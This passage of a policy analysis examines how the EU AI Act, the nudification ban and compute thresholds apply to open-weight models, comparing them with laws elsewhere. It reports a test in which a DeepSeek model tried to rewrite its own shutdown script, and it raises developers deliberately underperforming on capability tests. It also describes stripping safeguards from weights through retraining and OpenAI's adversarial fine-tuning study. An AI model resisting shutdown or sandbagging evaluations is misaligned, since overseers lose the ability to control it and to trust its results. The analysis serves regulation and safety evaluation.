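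Before the ban became law, BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, warned that a nudification ban needed careful assessment because it might affect the legality of open-source general-purpose models. The final text neither names bare weights nor exempts them. If a release counts as a system, an open-source licence won't exempt its publisher from the ban.

### An open model that obeys a plain request

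Suppose a company publishes an image-editing model with a small program for running it, and advertises the package for retouching holiday photos. Anyone who uploads a picture of a real woman and asks for her clothes to be removed reliably gets a realistic nude.

Because the release includes the program, it is a system. The prohibited outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, it requires no technical modification, and nothing in the package prevents it. The company therefore breaks the ban, even if its advertising is innocent. If it had published only the weights, it probably would not have broken the ban, and whoever wrote a program for them would have been the system's provider. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems create the same odd incentive to let someone else finish the system.

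Such models are not rare. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics reported on image tools on Hugging Face. Seven of the nine top tools undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt, and only 3% had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). The tools were "Spaces", small applications that people run through Hugging Face's website (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, among others. A Space is a system, not a bare model, but the results give some idea of what image models will do when nobody adds a filter.

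The company in the example might add a filter, but if the filter is part of the accompanying program, a user can delete it, perhaps by removing a single line of code. Under recital 12, safeguards have to withstand foreseeable circumvention that involves no significant technical modification, and deleting a line is hardly significant. A publisher of an open system therefore probably needs to build some protection into the weights, where it is harder to remove.

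The publisher must also be able to correct misuse. If it learns from a newspaper that people are using its model to make fake nude images of schoolgirls, it can replace the files on its download page, warn the businesses that build on the model, and ask repositories to delete copies, but it can do nothing about copies on private computers. Recital 12 allows for this limit, since corrective measures need only be reasonable for the system, including how its provider released it. The recital gives open-source releases as an example.

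This spares publishers an impossible duty, but a developer then has fewer duties after release the more control it gives up. One could offset this by requiring more before release from developers who won't be able to fix problems later. The recital allows that approach, because preventive measures must be reasonable "for the specific AI system", but does not require it.

### A model that needs further training first

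A more careful developer keeps nude pictures out of its training data, so its model produces smudges when a user asks for a nude. A stranger then collects a few thousand pornographic images, retrains the model on them over a weekend and puts the new version online.

The original developer is liable only if the outcome required no "significant technical modification", a term that neither Article 5(1a) nor recital 12 defines. If "significant" refers to effort, a weekend of retraining with someone else's script may not qualify, and a model that was lawful in 2026 might become unlawful in 2028 because retraining had become easier. If it refers to what the modification does, giving a model an ability it lacked is significant even when it takes little effort. The second reading seems better because the developer can check on the day of release what its model can do. It would give less protection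 to a developer whose model already had the ability and had only been trained to refuse, because removing the refusals with a few hours of training would not add a new ability.

If the modification is significant, the ban does not apply to the original developer. The duty to correct misuse is part of the same condition and also ceases to apply, so the developer need not respond even if the retrained version becomes notorious.

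The stranger is in a worse legal position. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, has made a new system and is liable for it. This isn't the wording of Article 5(1a), but it follows from the Act's definition of a provider if the stranger offers a finished system on the EU market.

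AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin nonprofit, had argued that providers should not be liable in cases like this, where third parties misuse their systems or get round the safeguards, as long as the providers take appropriate precautions and the systems don't explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. Shultz and colleagues recommend that the new rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models. The two positions are compatible if authorities pursue the person who retrained the model rather than the original developer, but that person may have used a false name and live outside the EU.

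### An add-on trained on one person's face

People often adapt an image model by training a small file, commonly called a LoRA, rather than publishing a whole new model. The file adjusts some of the model's calculations when a user loads the two together. Someone with a set of photos of one woman can make a LoRA that puts her face and body into any scene the underlying model can draw.

An add-on is useless by itself, so it is even less like a system than the full weights are. Alexandersson treats someone who makes an add-on to undress people in images as a provider. That seems right in spirit, and it is easy to justify when the maker bundles the add-on with a model and a program. If the add-on is offered alone, treating its maker as a provider requires reading "AI system" broadly.

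An add-on that reproduces one person's likeness is harder still to govern, because it need not have a sexual purpose and its maker may label it fan art. The underlying model may be able to draw nudes of imaginary people, which the ban on intimate images doesn't cover. Neither file alone produces a nude of a real person, but anyone who loads both can make one in seconds. The definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse in Article 3(13) covers this situation well, since it includes misuse that results from interaction with other systems. The ban is difficult to apply, however, because it covers a system and its outcome, and here two publishers have each supplied only part of the system.

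The person who combines the parts and offers the resulting system to the public is the obvious provider. Someone who combines them at home for private use is not a provider, and probably not a deployer either. The maker of the add-on may also not count as a provider if they share it as a hobby, since placing a system on the market requires commercial activity.

Correction is unusually easy in one respect, because the woman can recognise herself in the add-on's title or sample pictures and report it. The site that stores the file can then delete it without affecting other users of the model. The file may already be on other sites, but deleting it can at least make it harder to find.

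### A website that runs the model

A website that undresses people in uploaded photos is clearly an AI system, and its purpose is to make such images. Its operator can also correct misuse, as the provider of any closed model can. Recital 12 suggests that a provider with this much control could track and report misuse, within the limits of data protection law.

The operator will usually say that customers have consent. Mantzarlis found that most of the large sites rely on checkboxes and pop-up warnings for this. He and a colleague tested ten of them with a lifelike photo of a woman who did not exist. No site rejected the photo because of its content, eight began undressing the woman without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

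The test did not prove that any site had broken the ban, because the ban protects only real, identifiable people. But the sites went ahead even though an imaginary woman can't have consented, so they evidently checked very little. Recital 12 calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent, which a box ticked by the uploader on that person's behalf hardly provides.

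At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the label is accurate, each site is the provider of its system and Alibaba is the provider of the model. Alibaba published the weights for general use and, if a site runs its own copy, cannot see the photos or stop the service. This is the easiest of the four cases for the law because the site that breaks the ban also intends the banned use, holds the evidence and controls the service.

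Police and other officials would have trouble enforcing the ban even if every model were closed. On the morning it began to apply, nine of the ten largest nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, but before the ban took effect only eight member states had designated a market surveillance authority, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*.

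New guidelines may resolve some of the uncertainty about the other cases, though a court could still read the Act differently. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces draft guidelines on how the ban applies, which complement the guidelines of 2025. Anyone can comment on the draft until 8 January 2027. How the final version treats bare weights and "significant technical modification" will matter most to publishers of open models.

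### Older offences on tools for crime

Hacking tools pose a similar problem for criminal law because both security testers and criminals use them. Article 6 of the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, requires countries to make it a crime to produce, sell or distribute a program if it was designed or adapted primarily for committing offences such as illegal access and the accused intends it to be used for one. The article also protects authorised testing and the protection of computers.

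According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters chose the word "primarily" as a compromise. Covering only tools that serve solely criminal purposes would have made the rule almost useless, because prosecutors could rarely prove that a tool had no other use. If the rule had covered every tool that can be used for crime, liability would have depended entirely on the accused person's intent. The chosen wording usually excludes dual-use tools. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court read the German version similarly in 2009, holding that a program's mere suitability for crime was not enough.

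An open general-purpose model will nearly always fall outside such an offence. GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox fixes that have not yet been released into working exploits, but its publisher did not design it primarily for breaking into computers. Prosecutors would have to show that a developer had built or adapted a model for criminals and meant them to use it.

The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to AI. It contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator". The term covers anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, including programs and information in electronic form. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

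This offence and the EU ban have almost opposite gaps. A small add-on trained to produce abuse images is electronic information, so a British prosecutor need not show that it is a system or that its maker acted commercially. But the offence does not cover a company that carelessly publishes a general image model, even one that produces such images on request, because the company did not make it for that purpose. The EU ban can reach that company if the release counts as a system, but it may miss a hobbyist who makes the add-on.

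The difference in approach is defensible. A prison sentence should require a guilty purpose, or something close to it, but a product rule need not, because it mainly requires companies to test what they sell and fix the problems they find, with fines for those that don't.

### Whether "reasonable and adequate" is too vague

To obey the ban, a developer has to decide whether its safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", but the Act provides no test for this. The wording is also inconsistent, because Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden material, while under recital 12 it is enough that they "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of real people, but that users can get round the blocks. Under the stricter wording, even these companies, which are among the best-funded in the world, might be in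 breach.

Vague rules are harder on a publisher of open weights than on a website operator. The operator can install a better filter after hearing from a regulator, but the publisher needs adequate safeguards on the day of release. It also can't be sure whether an authority will judge it by the state of the art on that day or by what researchers have learned since. Because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, a cautious company may keep its weights private. AlgorithmWatch asked for a clear allocation of liability for much this reason, and Köver describes a fear among civil society groups that overregulation would leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it.

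Defenders of the wording can point out that such standards are common in law. Drivers, for example, must take reasonable care, though no statute lists every way of driving carelessly. A fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date, and companies could comply with it without making anyone safer. It would also make it harder for an authority to require less of an open publisher after release than of a website, which a flexible standard allows. Recital 14 adds a constitutional reason, defending the ban's interference with free expression and business as proportionate partly because providers of general tools need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures.

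For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts, as Jarovsky points out, so a start-up with a turnover of €500,000 would risk at most €35,000.

The reply is persuasive for websites and other hosted services, which can learn what the standard means by trial and error. For open releases, it is persuasive only in the clearest cases. A publisher can't complain that the law is unclear if its package has no safeguards and will edit a photo to make someone look naked on a plain request. A publisher whose model would need a new ability to do this is probably safe. Most open image models fall between these cases because they have refusals or filters that a moderately skilled person can remove. For them, the standard depends on a state of the art that barely exists, since nobody has yet shown how to build safeguards into published weights that reliably survive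 retraining.

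## Capability as the trigger for duties

A developer that publishes only model weights can mostly avoid the rules on intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, but not the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which bases the developer's duties on what the model can do.

Laws on explosives work similarly. A quarry owner must store dynamite safely even if she only wants to break rock, because dynamite is dangerous in anyone's hands. A lawmaker can likewise agree with the sceptic that use matters and still think that a strong enough capability, available to everyone, justifies precautions.

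The strictest duties in the chapter apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act ties that risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

A model's generality and capability are hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely heavily on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Models with more parameters, trained on more data, can usually do more, and compute combines both in one number.

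### Two thresholds

The lower threshold is 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The Commission considers it an indication that a model is general-purpose if the model was trained with more compute than this and can generate text, speech, or images or video from a written description. Training a model with about a billion parameters typically takes this much compute. After a public consultation, the Commission changed the figure it had first proposed, because some of the smaller models it had based that figure on were academic or non-profit research projects.

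This threshold is only an indicator. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to play chess is not general-purpose, and neither is one that can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile. One of the Commission's reference examples is an image generator with a billion parameters that took about 10^23 FLOP, so fairly ordinary image models may be close to the threshold.

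The higher threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower one. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text as amended to July 2026, presumes that a model above this threshold has high-impact capabilities and therefore systemic risk. The provider must then, among other duties, assess and reduce the risks, and it cannot use the exemptions for open-source models.

### Working out the compute

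For many large language models, a provider can estimate training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (the words and fragments of words that the model reads). The factor is six because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

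The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many leading open models instead use a design called mixture of experts, in which the model has many groups of parameters and activates only a few for each token. For example, Kimi K2 was among the strongest open models when Moonshot released it in July 2025. Moonshot reports that it has about 1 trillion parameters, activates 32 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

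| Model | Parameters in the formula | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 70 billion parameters | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Dense, 400 billion parameters | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Kimi K2, active parameters only | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Kimi K2, all parameters | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 9.3 × 10^25 | Yes |

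Whether Kimi K2 exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations depends on whether all its parameters are counted or only the active ones. The annex to the guidelines gives the parameter-count formula only for some dense models. Its general method multiplies the number of passes through the model in training by the number of operations in each pass. Inactive parameters require no operations, so only the active ones should count, which puts Kimi K2's main training run well below the threshold.

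Besides the main training run, providers must count the compute they use for later training and for generating private synthetic data, including any data they discard. To cross the threshold, Moonshot would have had to use more than twice as much compute on this additional work as on the main run, which seems unlikely for a model of that date. Newer open models could cross it more easily. One with 50 billion active parameters would reach 10^25 after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

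Providers can also estimate training compute from their hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If Nvidia's H100 chips run at half their peak speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

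Compute estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 might be slightly above the threshold. A larger gap comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The provider does not have to count the compute used to train the stronger model, so a distilled model can be much more capable than one would expect from its own training compute.

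### How the Commission classifies a model

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan and reserve computing power well in advance, so under the model guidelines they should estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the planned total is above the threshold, the Commission should learn of the model before it exists, and well before anyone can download it.

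The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks. It has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will compare the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and it expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to rise as models improve.

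Open models are usually some months behind the best closed ones, so under a rising bar the provider of an open model might argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. But a model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers can still do harm after a closed model becomes better at it. Defenders of the rising bar could reply that hospitals will by then have had time to use the better model to fix their systems, though that may only be true of hospitals with good security staff.

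Under paragraph 40 of the guidelines, a provider cannot avoid classification by arguing that its model presents no systemic risk because of existing or planned mitigations. Those mitigations count towards meeting the provider's duties, but the duties still apply. This rule is particularly sensible for open releases. Without it, a developer could train its model to refuse dangerous requests, obtain an exemption on that basis and publish the weights, and a stranger could then remove the refusals in an afternoon.

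Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to classify. It could count as a mitigation or as evidence of weaker capability. Even as evidence of weaker capability, it would probably not be enough to exempt the developer from the duties, because a model trained without material on pathogens can still match the most advanced models at writing code and planning attacks on computer networks.

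A model below 10^25 FLOP can also have systemic risk, but its provider does not have to notify the Commission. The guidelines say that, until the Commission adopts further criteria, only the compute threshold and certain modifications of already classified models trigger notification. For other models, the Commission has to make the designation itself.

Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, compute, results on capability tests, the kinds of input and output, and the number of users. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. This matters for open models that people run as agents, which might be dangerous even at a modest size.

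The criteria on users suit closed services much better than open models. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider of a closed service has a customer list, whereas the publisher of a file that anyone can download may have no registered users, even if many European businesses run the model. The Commission could still consider downloads as part of its overall assessment, but it could not rely on the presumption.

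A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to models that the Commission should designate. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel has 60 members and had recently held its first meeting when enforcement was about to begin. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. None of these steps requires evidence of what a particular user intends.

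### A biological model that may escape the Act

Designation applies only to general-purpose models. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that this leaves out some models that the Act's drafters were clearly worried about. ESM3 is a family of protein-design models. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research. The two larger versions run only on the developer's service, which screens requests.

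The paper compares ESM3's documented abilities with seven steps needed to carry out a biological attack and concludes that the model could make four of them easier. These judgements are subjective, and the paper acknowledges that they were not tested in experiments. It also cites researchers who think that current biological tools add little to real-world risk. The danger from ESM3 is therefore unproven, but the Act's strictest duties include finding out how dangerous a model is, so the lack of proof is a weak reason to exempt it from them.

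ESM3 generates proteins, but the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models requires a model to generate human language, images or video. The guidelines also list models of physical systems as examples that are not general-purpose. If ESM3 is not general-purpose, the Commission can't designate it as a systemic risk, however dangerous it might be. Yet Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the inputs and outputs that the Commission should consider. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* points to the same contradiction between the Act and the guidelines.

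The open version may also fall short on compute. Qureshi and colleagues give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the lower threshold of 10^23. But they also report 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, and by the usual formula a single pass over that data takes only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Training would have needed more than 15 passes to reach the threshold. The larger figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. If it belongs to that version, the model that anyone can download meets neither the language nor the compute criterion of the indicator, which strengthens the paper's conclusion that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it.

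There are also arguments for treating ESM3 as general-purpose. Recital 98 of the Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. ESM3 performs several distinct tasks, although all of them concern proteins. The guidelines are not binding, and they allow that a model may, exceptionally, be general-purpose without meeting their indicator. The Commission could therefore classify ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it. This, together with revising the guidelines, is the paper's preferred short-term remedy.

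Treating several tasks within biology as enough would stretch the word "general" rather far, and a versatile weather model might then qualify too. The paper's other main suggestion is to amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous specialist model without first calling it general-purpose. This would be slower, but it would better match the worry about ESM3, which has little to do with how many different tasks the model can do. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest using other EU laws, such as export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, though export controls would not address misuse inside the EU.

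### Whether compute is a good trigger

The best argument for using training compute as the trigger is that a developer knows it early. A developer can estimate compute before training and calculate it from its own records afterwards, whereas a trigger that works only after an open release comes too late for much of what the law might require. The developer also can't change the figure by rewriting its marketing, as it might with intended purpose. And the figure doesn't depend on who downloads the model or what they plan to do with it.

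Capability tests measure something closer to what lawmakers care about than training compute, but most of them require a trained model. Developers might also make their models score badly on purpose, just as they now tune them to score well. Compute is harder to hide because a few million chip-hours would show up in a developer's own accounts.

Compute is nevertheless a rough guide to danger, and the European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy. A chess program can use a lot of compute and be harmless, while a specialist protein model might be dangerous with far less. Training compute also leaves out what users add later. Someone who runs an open model can let it work longer on each problem or connect it to other software, and either may let it do things it could not do in the developer's tests. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, people may understand a model's full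 abilities better only once it is on the market.

The threshold is also becoming outdated, because better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, while the largest companies keep using more of it. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also supported revising it. That November, the industry group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Digital Omnibus proposal had not raised the "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025).

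Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold within months and the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Omnibus amended the Act in July but left the threshold in place.

The law covers too many models if dozens pass a threshold that lawmakers meant for the most advanced. It also covers too few if a model like Kimi K2 can be among the best open models of its day with less than a third of the threshold compute. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but worsen the second. At 10^26 FLOP, the law would no longer cover the dense model with 400 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 would fall below the threshold even if all its parameters counted.

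A more sensible reform would use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and tests of particular abilities to decide which of those present systemic risk. The Act already allows this, since the Commission can both change the compute threshold and add benchmarks to it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports, citing an internal note, that the Commission had made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but had given the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. If that order holds, the Commission may change the threshold before it has done much work on the other criteria.

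Recital 111 also allows thresholds to take into account how a provider will place its model on the market. The Commission could therefore set a lower threshold for models whose weights will be public, because their providers will have fewer chances to correct a mistake. Developers would object that this penalises openness, and a much lower threshold would burden universities and small companies whose models pose no threat. A slightly lower threshold would be easier to defend, particularly if it led only to more testing before release.

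### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act also use compute to determine which developers have special safety duties. All three set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's.

| Law | Trigger for the strictest duties | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | In application since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
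| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As amended in 2026, much the same as California's | Similar, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus further conditions in a decree | Assess and reduce risks, monitor and respond to safety incidents, report to the government | In force since January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines |

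A dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26 operations. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would have the strictest duties in the EU, but the model would fall below the threshold in the other three places.

None of these laws has a general exemption for open release. In SB 53, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, which describes publishing weights quite well. A large developer must therefore publish its report on a new model when it releases the weights, as it would for a closed service. The Korean safety duties apply to AI systems, so it could be unclear whether they cover a file of weights alone, as it is under the EU's ban on sexual images.

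New York's law could have affected open release much more. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer with no way to withdraw its model might have struggled to meet that test. The amended law drops the ban and relies mostly on disclosure, as California's does.

The American laws also combine capability with company size. In California, a developer whose model is above the compute threshold but whose revenue is below $500 million must publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents, but does not need a safety framework. This spares small companies some paperwork, and for a closed service the developer's size may also indicate how many people use the model. Size is a very poor indicator for an open model, because cloud companies and hobbyists can download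 the weights from a start-up with no revenue and run the model as widely as an equally capable one from a large company.

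## What a developer can be required to do before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test the model, retrain it, delay its release or decide not to release it. The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk apply to both open and closed models, but a developer planning an open release has to do most of the required work while it still controls the model.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the text of the duties. A provider must:

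- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The European Commission's *Recital 114* says providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Another recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says providers must notify the Commission early, especially if they plan an open release, because the necessary measures are harder to take afterwards.

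Article 55 is only a page long, so the details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission has accepted as a way to show compliance. Zacherl (2025) reproduces the full text in *Code of Practice*. Only the Code's safety and security chapter concerns models with systemic risk. Following the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must still meet the duties in Article 55 and convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

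### Who has signed

In September 2026, the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included several publishers of open models, among them Mistral, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, OpenAI and the image-model company Black Forest Labs. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign.

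The companies behind many of the strongest open models are therefore outside the Code. They have the same legal duties if they offer those models in the EU, but the Commission has to assess each company's methods separately. Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office would also treat signatories as acting in good faith during the first year, until August 2026, even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

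### Testing for the worst user

Suppose a million people download a model, and one person in 100,000 would use it for a serious attack if it were good enough to help. On average, ten of the downloaders would be dangerous, and the chance that there are none is 0.99999 to the power of a million, or about 1 in 22,000. The developer can't tell who they are and, once the weights are public, can't stop them. To assess the risk of an attack, the developer therefore has to ask what those people could do with the model, because the behavior of a typical user reveals little about that risk.

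Anyone who has the weights can remove safeguards that the developer added after training. If the developer tests the model only with those safeguards in place, it is testing a version that the ten people don't have to use.

The Code deals with this mainly through its rules on testing. It lists both the release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards as sources of risk. Testers must draw out at least as much ability as the relevant attackers could, and they must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also check whether the remaining safeguards withstand deliberate attack and consider how likely they are to weaken later. The provider then reports to the AI Office how risky the model is with its safeguards and when testers have drawn out everything they can. The Code gives 20 working days as a suitable period for most of these evaluations. Independent outside evaluators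 must normally test the model too.

Tests of a hosted model can be a poor guide to how a downloaded copy will behave. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI of a DeepSeek model with and without the provider's filters. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the filters and 40% of the time without them. A developer that tested only the filtered version would have underestimated the unfiltered rate by a factor of more than three. Worst-case testing is therefore relevant to well-meaning users as well as criminals, since a legitimate business that runs the weights without filters would have the same problem.

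A developer doesn't need to know users' intentions to test what its model could do for someone with bad ones. It still has to decide what kind of attacker to assume. The attackers who matter most are those for whom the release makes a difference. A government hacking unit that can train its own models may gain little from an open release, and a teenager with a laptop may be unable to do what the testers did. A developer that assumes a weak attacker will get a reassuring result, so the AI Office should examine that assumption as carefully as the test scores.

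### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since 2019, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. The researchers assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

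The researchers then modified the model as an attacker might. They made one version as capable as they could at tasks relevant to biological threats and gave it web access. They trained another for hacking, using exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. They compared both versions with other open models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields.

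Both versions did worse than o3. The biology version may have been slightly more capable than other open models, but on most of the tests at least one existing open model scored about as well. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The company also asked outside experts to review the method. According to the gpt-oss model card, they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11.

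OpenAI probably did all this for a model below the EU's compute threshold. According to the model card, training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, that comes to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 40% of the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Worst-case testing therefore seems affordable for a large company, but a university that had trained a model of the same size might struggle to find a few million dollars more to test it this way.

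The study's comparison with o3 shows whether the model exceeds a fixed level of danger. Its comparison with other open models shows how much the release adds to what people can already download, which researchers call marginal risk. Marginal risk is worth measuring because withholding a model does little good if people can already download an equally dangerous one. But it is a bad rule for deciding on releases on its own, because small increases add up. If each new model is 5% more capable than the last, the best open model after ten releases is 63% more capable than the one they started with. A fixed limit prevents this. In this case, OpenAI both set the limit and judged whether its model had reached it.

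Another limit of the result is that Wallace and colleagues could test only what an attacker could do with the methods of 2025. People will still have the weights in 2028, along with better methods for improving them.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model fails a worst-case test, the developer can't fix the problem by training it to refuse, because the test assumes that someone will remove the refusals. A more promising approach is to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material.

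O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text that could help with biological weapons. One program searched every document for suspicious terms, and a second examined the documents the first had flagged. The filtering used less than 1% of the total compute.

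The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly the length of two thousand long books. The models substantially resisted this training, more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after training.

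Filtering a model's training data makes an attack harder, because the attacker first has to find or write two thousand books' worth of material. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone includes it in the request or connects the model to a search engine. An attacker who has the right documents but doesn't understand them might therefore get a good deal of help.

The models were also small. Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 model, has about 145 times as many parameters, and a model of that size may be better at inferring what was filtered out of its training data. A later paper, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), lists 16 unsolved problems, including some in training data, evaluation and monitoring. Filtering is probably the best safeguard open developers have at present, but the evidence does not yet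 show that it would be enough for a leading model.

Developers also have to filter training data early. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in the finished model may have to repeat the main training run, at a cost of millions of dollars, and will be tempted to judge the risk acceptable instead. Early notification helps because the AI Office can then ask about the training data before the provider has spent the money.

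### Kimi K3.1 Pro and skills that serve both sides

In October 2026 Moonshot applied the same idea to hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a report in The Next Web (2026), says the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

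Without the filtering, the new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points over the old one. The filtering removed 9.5 of these, or about a sixth, so the published model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. The reduction may matter more than it seems, though, because the share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If the lost tasks were the hardest and most dangerous ones, Moonshot may have achieved more than the scores suggest, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether they were.

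Filtering seems to have worked much better for biology in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two tests are hard to compare. This is probably because much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in specialised texts, which a developer can leave out without making the model worse at anything most customers want. But hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can find and correct a mistake in a program already has most of the knowledge an attacker needs. To remove that knowledge, Moonshot would have had to make the model so bad at code that nobody would have wanted it.

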